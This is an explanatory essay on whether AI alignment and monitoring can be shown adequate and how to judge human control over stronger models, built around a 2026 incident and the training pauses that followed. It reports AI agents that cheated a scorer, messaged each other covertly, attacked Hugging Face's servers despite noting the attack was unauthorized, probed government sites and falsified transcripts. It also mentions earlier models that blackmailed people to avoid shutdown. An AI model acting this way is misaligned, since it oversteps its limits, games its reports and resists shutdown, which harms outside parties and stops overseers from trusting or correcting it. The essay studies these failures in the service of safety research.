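# Whether AI alignment and monitoring can be shown to be good enough, and how to judge human control over a stronger model

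## The question and the events that raised it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it tries to do what people intend and keeps to human principles, including in new situations and when nobody is watching. Monitoring means watching a system's actions, written reasoning or internal activity to notice misbehaviour. On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling means training models with more and more computing power, which he says has driven most of the field's progress.

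Pachocki worried that models may gain intelligence faster than researchers learn to align them and to check the result. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, with AI doing a growing share of the work on its own successors. He did not call present models too dangerous to use, and he described OpenAI's newest, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

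Pachocki asked developers to slow down voluntarily, and often, until they share common safety bars, and asked governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. Each company currently writes its own rules about which protections it needs at each level of capability, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Pachocki wants such commitments to become mandatory across the industry and to be enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In November, Pachocki (2026) went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposing limits on capability that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

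OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that would also bind its rivals. Pachocki says the company is steering its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Still, his statement counts against OpenAI's products as much as anyone's. Some researchers had become less worried about AI risk the winter before. Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

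### How developers make a model

A current model begins as a very large network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an optimization procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the same predictions would have been a little better. Developers measure the result by perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a text the model has not trained on, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a log-perplexity of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and 0.70 to about 50%.

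Those small differences matter a great deal. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Free Press Journal) lists the figures that Pachocki published in November: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw its models become transformative in mathematics and computer security. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the curve. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) notes that the figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code and do not allow direct comparison with models tested on other data.

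A second stage of training, reinforcement learning, makes the predictor useful. The model attempts tasks, a grader (often another AI) scores the attempts, and the optimization procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools, such as the ability to run programs or open web pages. During tests, developers usually confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

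Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" because engineers choose the data, the tasks and the optimization step, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network behaves. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot fully explain why the whole network acts as it does. He says that large training runs are still experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Engineers must therefore rely mostly on observation to learn how a model will behave.

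### Goals, values and new situations

Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes following instructions in the right order of authority and working out what people want. Value alignment is the ability to hold high-level principles and act reasonably on them when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the surroundings are unfamiliar or hostile. He admits that the distinction is blurry, because caring about a goal requires inferring the intent behind it. When he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

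Developers train for alignment in two main ways, and he finds a weakness in each. The first is to score a model's actions against a written specification or "constitution" during reinforcement learning. This works well on average, but it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. The second is to draw on the examples of good conduct already in pretraining data. But if a model with generally decent habits of thought then goes through heavy training on very hard objectives, it can learn to use those habits to justify whatever achieves the objective.

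Both weaknesses are problems of generalization, the way behaviour learned in training carries over to situations that training did not contain. Pachocki calls this the fundamental challenge of alignment. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of it, and he doubts they will have one soon without help from stronger AI. In the meantime, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring, especially reading chains of thought, though he reports that this is becoming less reliable. Developers also use safeguards that prevent or limit harm without depending on the model's motives, such as cutting a sandbox off from the internet. In July 2026, alignment, monitoring and safeguards all failed together.

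### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended them to work alone, without internet access. For 198 of the 898 tasks, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some agents had received impossible tasks.

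Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Without any person directing them to, about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. The agents gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

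The agents were apparently trying to improve their scores. Many had already obtained their flags by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had done so, and they looked for information about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their results. The published accounts differ somewhat in emphasis. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers. On either account, this was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by means its makers did not intend. OpenAI found that related kinds of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that the training had reinforced them.

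The agents' reasoning makes the episode useful for judging alignment. Some wrote that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorized, but continued anyway. Pachocki points out that the agents still kept to one boundary and did not try to manipulate people into helping them. He takes this combination as a failure of generalization, since they disregarded the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

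OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. The first known note from one agent to others dates from 12 May, during training. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access late that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know that a message board existed, and they had the affected system repaired and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led to the investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later acknowledged, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing with tools.

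Outsiders could examine only part of this. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI without payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's planned repairs. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small. Where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer and not people, but human investigators have to work from the same transcripts.

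### The pauses and where they stand

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. It cited the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

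A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It later gave a different cause for the pause, a research model that had gained limited internet access in September (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause had lasted 11 days (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, The Tribune), which puts its start at 20 September.

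In between, OpenAI had directed teams of agents to break out of its own research environments. They succeeded, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is weaker than saying that no route exists. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

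Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also slowed some of its work by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei says Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

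At the start of December, OpenAI was training again and Anthropic's delay was still in effect, though *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but it held some newer models back from general release. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI dropped a planned successor to Astra after the model did worse in safety tests.

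*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter techtrenches.dev, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or would see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its standard is met. The objection is largely right, though the article points out that the delay also appears in the company's stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outside checks are possible in principle, since METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn to estimate how fast the company's models were improving.

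These disputes mix the question of whether a system is safe with the question of whether anyone can know that it is. The answers can differ. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents were already communicating in ways the company had forbidden, and the people who would soon have to respond did not know. A model may also be well aligned while its makers have no way to show it, and a careful developer would still have to hold it back. Pachocki considers the ability to validate alignment arguably more important at present than the techniques for producing it. Whether he is right depends first on what would count as solving the problem.

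## What "solved", "understood" and "under control" would mean

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines solving the problem as reaching two goals and meeting two further conditions. The goals are to avoid losing control of AI (Safety) and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI (Benefits). Superintelligent AI is far better than any human expert at practically every mental task. The further conditions are that people actually build superintelligent agents (Creation) and become able to draw out those agents' main beneficial abilities safely (Elicitation). People have drawn out an ability when the agent performs as well as it would if it were trying its hardest to do the task as they wanted.

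Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. It might resist being shut down, lie about its abilities, interfere with its own training or escape from the computers that confine it. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead. This could happen without any single AI planning it, if many systems with different aims each took some power and went on competing with one another. Access to benefits requires only that some people could use superintelligent AI to cure diseases, whether or not they choose to.

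Besides solving the problem, people could avoid it or handle it. They avoid it by not building superintelligent agents, as is the case today. They handle it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can use them only for limited work such as mathematics research, or only under severe restrictions. In either case, they might still get most of the benefits by other means, such as large numbers of fast agents that are only somewhat better than people. Carlsmith would also give up benefits for safety if he had to.

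Carlsmith's definition of "solved" does not require safety to last forever, or careful developers to be able to keep up with the most reckless ones. People could solve alignment in his sense and still lose control soon afterwards, because a rogue AI was already loose or a rival took less care. His earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024) also allows for superintelligences that do not share people's values, provided that people control them and get the work they wanted. Aligning the AI itself is therefore one way to solve the problem as he defines it, and confining it might be another.

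The notes break any AI safety goal into six components: the abilities the system should have, the things it should not do, the work people want to get from it, how well the method competes with less careful ones, verification, and scaling. Verification is how confident people want to be that they have achieved the rest, and scaling is how confident they want to be that the same techniques would work on more capable models. Carlsmith holds that solving the problem does not strictly require either, so a superintelligent system that is in fact safe and useful meets his standard even if nobody knows why it is safe and useful.

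OpenAI once set a different standard. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that was to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, and a footnote specified that a solution must include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. By that standard, aligning a superintelligence is not enough if nobody can show that it is aligned. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Carlsmith was describing an outcome and OpenAI was describing what a research team would have to deliver. Carlsmith treats evidence separately in another essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, which lists risk evaluation, safety progress and the restraint of capabilities as things that success depends on. But a developer deciding whether to train the next model cannot use a fact that nobody knows, so OpenAI's old standard is better for that decision.

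### Three strengths of "solved"

People who call alignment solved or unsolved may have any of three claims in mind. The weakest is that a particular model is safe in a particular use. A stronger claim is that the method that made it safe will also work on the next model. The strongest is that the method works on models of any ability.

A model can be safe in a given use whatever its motives, because it is too weak to do much damage or because the developer has cut it off from everything it could damage. Carlsmith's notes place the end of this protection at the point where AI systems could take over if they tried. People's safety then depends on the systems not choosing to. A long record of harmless behaviour from models below that threshold is weak evidence about a model above it, because the earlier models did not have the option of taking over.

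Evan Hubinger accepted the weak claim and rejected the stronger ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", but the problem as a whole hard and unsolved. *Alignment is not solved*, by Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's 2023 team, gives some evidence on how well methods carry over. He writes that it was not obvious beforehand that developers could keep models aligned while greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Several early models that went through a lot of it behaved worrisomely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed high rates of deception or lying. Leike still thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, but he told Transformer that this does not make it solved.

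Carlsmith calls the strongest claim "safety at all scales" and sets it aside because he thinks people should not try to work out now how to build the most powerful agents that physics allows. The first superintelligent systems can help with that, and if they report that they cannot find a safe way to go further, people working alone would have done no better. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the report being honest. Carlsmith accepts this and assumes that the systems would be motivated to help keep their successors safe and useful. His route to highly capable AI therefore proceeds from one model to the next, and an undetected failure at an early step could undermine the help that people rely on later.

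Pachocki's argument requires the middle claim. He thinks no laboratory has reached the "sufficient degree" needed to justify further scaling at maximum speed. Evidence that today's products are safe does not meet that standard, because every large training run produces a system that nobody has observed before. He wants researchers to build up safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) step by step for more capable AIs, rather than find one method that works at every level of capability. Developers would therefore have to renew the claim for each generation.

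Pachocki's version of the claim is demanding for two reasons. He wants confidence in safety to limit scaling, so a method that works without anyone knowing that it works would satisfy Carlsmith but not him. How good the method must be also depends on how fast the developer moves. A developer going as fast as possible has to trust its method across a large jump in ability, with little time to study the result, while a slower one can take smaller steps or examine each model for longer. The same method could therefore be good enough for the slower developer but too weak for the faster one, so Pachocki can consider the problems insufficiently solved without calling current models unsafe.

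### Aligned or not, readable or not

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, and monitoring concerns what people can find out about it. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model reveals. A system may be aligned, monitorable, both or neither.

If a system is aligned and readable, people can watch it work and see that its reasons fit its actions. Their confidence can reasonably grow as they observe more of its work, at least for the kinds of situation they have observed. The system might still behave badly in an unfamiliar situation, but people would have a good chance of catching it early.

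When a system is misaligned but its reasoning is readable, people can learn that something is wrong, and often what, before they decide whether to retrain it or shut it off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to this case, since they made remarks about authorization. But readable reasoning protects people only if a person or program reads it in time.

When a system is aligned but unreadable, people get good results but cannot establish that those results will continue. A misaligned system with reasons to behave well for the moment would produce the same results. GPT-6 Astra may be a step toward such a system, since Pachocki reports both better alignment and less reliable monitoring of reasoning. Future claims of better alignment could therefore rest on weaker evidence, even if they are true.

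Finally, a system may be neither aligned nor readable. Until such a system does visible harm, people cannot tell it from an aligned system that is equally hard to read.

A simple calculation shows how much readability matters. Suppose that an aligned system always passes monitoring, and that the monitor catches a misaligned system with probability *d*. Passing then multiplies the odds that the system is aligned by 1/(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.95, the factor is 20, so even odds become 20 to 1. If *d* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so passing provides almost no evidence of alignment. If *d* is zero, no record of good behaviour, however long, changes the odds.

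Developers therefore need a good estimate of *d*. OpenAI's 2023 plan included a way to get one. OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. The estimate could still be too high, because planted misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that arises unintentionally in training.

### Stronger in what?

Here, a model is stronger than its overseers if it exceeds them in enough abilities, though not necessarily all, that they cannot check all its work directly. Pachocki similarly says that an AI need only surpass people in enough respects to be useful or dangerous. This threshold is far below Carlsmith's superintelligence, so people will have to oversee stronger models well before anyone builds an AI that is better at nearly everything.

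Even a single ability may not reduce to one number. *Superhuman isn't well specified* uses persuasion as its example. A system might be better than any person at getting people to donate five dollars, but worse than many people at getting someone to join a monastery or enter rehab. Its success may also depend on whether listeners know they are talking to an AI. Much of what people want from an AI that does a whole job is similarly hard to measure.

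David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that once a system becomes much better than the best people at a task, they often cannot tell. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded the moves of a chess program such as Mac Hack VI, and their grades would have tracked the progress of such programs for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess programs could still be ranked without human judges, because they can play each other. The results of those games show that programs did not become vastly better than the top grandmasters until about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

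Skill in chess also has a ceiling. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes a player who makes an imperfect move 1% of the time, in games of fifty moves. She makes one mistake every two games on average, so she plays at least half of her games perfectly. If she breaks even in those games and loses all the others, she still takes a quarter of the points from an opponent who never makes a mistake. In chess's Elo rating system, that score corresponds to a gap of about 190 rating points, so no opponent could be rated much more than 190 points above her, however intelligent it is.

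In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Tom Stafford points out that chess programs can estimate the quality of every move a person makes. Researchers have applied them to 125 years of professional tournaments, but a grandmaster cannot grade the programs in return.

Most work has no tournaments, and Manheim uses medical examples to show why that is a problem. An AI might find cancer on a scan where no doctor can see any. If researchers score it against the doctors' labels, it appears to have made a mistake. They might discover a year later that the patient did have cancer, but only if someone went back to look, and Manheim doubts that anyone would. The problem is worse for treatment, because if the AI recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous for the patient, they will refuse to give it and never learn that it would have worked. Self-driving cars do have a measurable outcome,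 the number of accidents, but they keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds.

Manheim expects people to recognise superhuman ability in some areas, such as mathematics, where they can check a proof that no person could have found. On his argument, ability can be measured past the human level only when systems compete with one another, someone can verify the answer, or someone checks the outcome later. In other areas, human judgements set the scale, so it stops near the level of the best humans. A company could therefore begin to oversee a stronger model without any test result that marked the change. Pachocki reports a milder form of this problem at OpenAI, where he finds it increasingly difficult to say exactly how capable the newest systems are.

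### Predicting, explaining and checking

People who say they understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, explain why it does it, or check whether its results are right. These are separate abilities, and the system's strength affects each one differently.

The limit on prediction is the oldest of these observations. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story similar to one he had in mind about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to the passage from Vinge in *Vingean uncertainty*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, argued the point using chess. If Deep Blue's programmers had been able to predict each of its moves, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves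 themselves. They could not play that well, so they could not predict the moves, at least without the aid of a machine, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds.

They could still predict that Deep Blue would win. The better a program plays, the surer its makers can be that it will win, and the less sure of its next move. *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, to explain how both can be true. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move, such as 5% to each of twenty moves if the observer has no idea which it will choose. RandomBlue then draws its move at random from those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations of both players on any single turn, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, while a surprising move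 by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. People who know a strong player's goal therefore know something that their predictions of its individual moves do not contain.

The chess example is reassuring only because the programmers knew Deep Blue's goal, having written the rule by which it compared positions. Nobody writes such a rule for a trained network, and alignment research has to find out whether the network has the intended goal. People can recognise skill without knowing its purpose. *Vingean uncertainty* imagines an alien machine with well-placed metal pipes and superconducting cables, whose discoverers could tell that intelligent beings had built it without knowing what it was for. People who oversee a stronger model could likewise be sure that it will succeed at something without knowing what that is.

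A system can also be unpredictable without being more capable than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a system that is less competent than a person overall but still surprises people, because it searches options that they find hard to think about. Conversely, superior ability need not make a system unpredictable in a very small domain. Even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the game.

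A person can explain how a system makes choices without being able to predict them. Deep Blue's programmers could not have foreseen its moves, but they could correctly explain that it searched through possible continuations and chose the move it rated most likely to win. Conversely, someone who uses a chatbot every day may predict its answers to familiar questions quite well without knowing anything about the network. But predictions from experience are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an explanation of how the system chooses would help most.

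People can sometimes check an answer without knowing who produced it or how. For example, anyone can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them. Carlsmith distinguishes checking an output from having confidence in the process that produced it. People need more confidence in the process as outputs become harder to judge.

So it makes no sense to demand that people predict everything a stronger model will do. *Vinge's Principle* draws this conclusion for any agent that approves the design of a more capable successor, since the agent must decide without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. A company that releases a model stronger than its own staff is in the same position, but it could still meet a more limited standard. It would need to predict the outcomes that matter, for example that the model will not break into other companies' servers, and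 explain the model's choices well enough to extend those predictions to new situations. Where mistakes would be serious, it would also need a way to check the results.

### The parts of control

Human control is people's lasting ability to notice what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. Several of the rogue behaviours on Carlsmith's list weaken particular parts of this ability. A system that lies about its abilities makes it harder to notice what it is doing, and one that manipulates its users damages their judgement. Interfering with training prevents correction, and a system that escapes onto other computers may be impossible to stop. A system can defeat control without attacking all four abilities, because each depends on some of the others. People cannot judge behaviour they have not noticed, and if they cannot judge it, they have no good reason to correct it.

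Some researchers use "control" more narrowly, to mean ensuring that an AI has no option of causing a catastrophe, whatever its motives. Carlsmith associates this usage with Redwood Research. These safeguards can support human control, but containing a system does not by itself show whether it is doing good work.

Human control can also end without what Carlsmith calls loss of control, which excludes power that people hand over willingly. People might let AI systems run companies, courts and armies because the systems do it better, and later find that they can no longer assess or reverse what those systems decide. This could happen without any AI going rogue. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman likewise hold that even an aligned system could leave human control. The definition includes the word "lasting" to exclude an ability that people are steadily giving away.

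Human control is not necessarily good, since a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would have a great deal of it. Carlsmith also worries that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case confining them and altering their minds could be seriously wrong. He assumes that it is better for people to know how to prevent rogue behaviour, but leaves open when they should use that knowledge.

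### Hard cases

A system could have good goals and still make plans that nobody can follow. It might, much as in Manheim's example, recommend treatments for a hospital's patients. The doctors see every recommendation and can switch the system off, so they can notice what it does and stop it, but they cannot judge its recommendations before the results come in. Refusing every treatment they do not understand would deny their patients the best ones, while approving everything would add no protection. Alignment in Carlsmith's sense may be solved, since the system is safe and provides its benefits, but the hospital's control is incomplete.

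This verdict applies even to a system that only does good, because the doctors would be in the same position if it had bad intentions and equally obscure plans. They can recover some control by judging results afterwards, which works for treatments that act quickly and can be reversed, but not for a decision whose effects appear after twenty years. Carlsmith expects people to feel tempted to defer to AI on more and more matters, because the systems may come to know better than they do what they would really want. He does not think solving alignment obliges anyone to defer. He hopes people will keep trying to understand their situation, with AI systems as honest assistants, even while they delegate a great deal.

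A different problem arises when a system obeys every order, including orders to stop, and accepts every correction, but chooses what its overseers see. They base their orders on the information it gives them, so it can steer them without disobeying. If it hides important facts on purpose, it is misaligned, and its obedience conceals this. It might also omit them unintentionally because it writes poor summaries. In either case the overseers are not in control, because they cannot notice what the system leaves out.

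Someone or something has to select what the overseers read. Nobody could have read everything that OpenAI's agents sent one another in July while the exchange was going on. The overseers need a source of information that the system does not choose, such as random samples from complete records. The system must also be unable to alter those records, unlike the transcripts that agents falsified in that incident.

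An overseer may be able to stop a system at any time but not know when she should. If she halts a share *s* of its runs without knowing which ones are harmful, on average she prevents a share *s* of the harm and loses the same share of the benefits. She could do as well without a stop button by running the system less often. The button helps only to the extent that she can stop harmful runs at a higher rate than harmless ones, and soon enough to prevent the damage. OpenAI's leaders were in this position in early July, when they could have ended the tests but did not know about the agents' message board.

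## Why judging control is said to come first

Pachocki ranks validation above alignment techniques because researchers lack a theory of generalization. Several further premises separate this remark from the conclusion that judging control must come first, and his essay supplies only some of them. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how training generalizes.
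2. They therefore have to find out whether an alignment method worked by checking the result.
3. Checking gets harder as models surpass the people and programs that do it.
4. Wrongly declaring a strong system safe may do irreversible harm, while wrongly declaring it unsafe costs only delay.
5. So people must be able to judge a stronger system before they build it or rely on it.

The premises about theory and checking are Pachocki's. He also reports that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, though Hubinger and Leike explain more clearly why overseers fall behind. The comparison between the two errors is a reconstruction. Pachocki writes that racing forward at all costs seems absurd given the stakes, but he does not weigh one error against the other. The conclusion is stronger than anything he wrote. He holds that confidence in safety must limit scaling, which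 allows developers to build the confidence and the system together.

### Working without a theory

Engineers can do good work without a theory. They built steam engines for more than a century before anyone properly explained how heat becomes work. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine near the easy end, the Apollo moon programme further up, and P versus NP, an open question in mathematics, further still. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger puts alignment near the easy end if developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect. He expects them to manage that, but thinks the evidence so far has not ruled out a problem as hard as Apollo.

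Garriga-Alonso thinks present tools will probably be enough. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models learn from pretraining what people consider good and bad, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. One of his examples is a test in which a trading agent, under pressure from its colleagues, bought shares on inside information. The agent almost never did this when the testers added instructions that strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they added instructions that encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent had been guessing at what its bosses wanted. He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave in which training a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

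These results are evidence that training often generalizes well, but nobody can use them to predict when it won't. The trading agent followed a rule that its testers had thought to write down. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was arguably not allowed, so a model can understand what people want without acting on it.

Researchers have made some successful predictions from theory. In early 2023, Hubinger and his co-authors argued that a network trained only to predict text would remain a predictor rather than become an agent with goals of its own. This has held up as models have grown, and he has lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone causes catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. But the prediction covers only the stage of training with the simplest objective. He gave his highest estimate, 20–25%, to reinforcement learning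 on long tasks such as running a company, where gathering money and influence raises the score. Developers had done little such training when he wrote, though he saw them moving towards it. Pachocki's premise therefore holds for the training that matters most.

### Progress by trial and repair

Without a theory, developers could try a method, fix whatever goes wrong and move on to the next model. Leike's optimism in *Alignment is not solved* is based on how well this worked in 2025. Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment is an automated audit. One AI puts the model into a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing shutdown unless it harms people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI grades what happened. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5,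 from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

The repairs were often simple. In tests, most of the earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic added some training examples, some reinforcement-learning tasks and some artificial data for the system that scores the model, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost nothing.

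Leike could see this progress because Anthropic had a way to measure it. He calls the audit very imperfect but says it has guided the company's repairs. His account therefore supports the premise that developers have to check whether models are aligned, however hard alignment turns out to be. A lack of good measures may also have slowed some of the work he describes. His team spent much of 2025 on supervising hard tasks whose results are difficult to grade, but it made little progress and does not really know why.

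Garriga-Alonso goes further, arguing in a passage quoted by Transformer that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not think a new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome everyone else, because new models need a great deal of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth. Each failure would be limited, so developers could learn from it.

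The Hugging Face incident fits part of this account, since the damage was limited and OpenAI extended its monitoring afterwards. But agents had already found a way to message one another by June, and OpenAI traced the attack to the agents only after the victim disclosed it. Developers cannot learn from a failure they have not noticed. They also need to be able to tell whether they have fixed a model or it has only stopped getting caught. If failures are survivable, judging control is less urgent but still necessary.

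Hubinger accepts that progress is smooth and that no single new model is likely to be able to take over the world. In an exchange with Garriga-Alonso, he said he worries more about a misaligned model that developers use to design its successor. That model could align the successor to itself and leave any takeover to the more capable system. Such a failure might do no visible damage until it was too late to correct.

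### The comparison with aviation

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. He writes that there is no grand theory of why airplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, people start requiring inspections. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for deviations. If someone invents flying saucers, engineers will apply the same methods to them, but they do not work out how to keep them from crashing before then.

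Decker doubts that anyone can align a system that does not exist yet. He points out that people who worried about AI in the 2000s imagined a discrete program and did not anticipate machine learning. He also regards an aligned AI as simply a capable one, since developers train AI to accomplish the goals they want.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied by asking whether this method would work on Decker, a character in a story he wrote. Decker falls into Hell, where slow, incompetent demons make him do clerical work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then decide to make millions of copies of him and his friends with superhuman strength, about a thousand for each demon. When Decker asks how they will prevent a revolt, they say that beatings have always worked and that they will handle new problems as they appear. The demons have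 plenty of evidence that he obeys, but all of it comes from a time when they could punish him.

The story assumes that the prisoner wants to escape, and Decker could object that an AI has no such wish. Alexander answers with the July incident, in which agents organised themselves and falsified records. He concludes only that AI belongs somewhere between airplanes and people. He also concedes that the agents did little to hide from humans, and that in some studies, misbehaviour learned in one kind of training did not immediately spread to other settings.

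The two sides disagree mainly about whether faults change in response to inspection. Metal fatigue is the same whether or not an inspection is coming, but a model that expects a particular check can behave differently because of it. If developers keep removing the faults they find, they may be left with the ones their checks miss. The incident is only partial evidence of this, because the agents were trying to fool a program, but it is enough to make aviation's record a poor guide to how well patching will work for AI.

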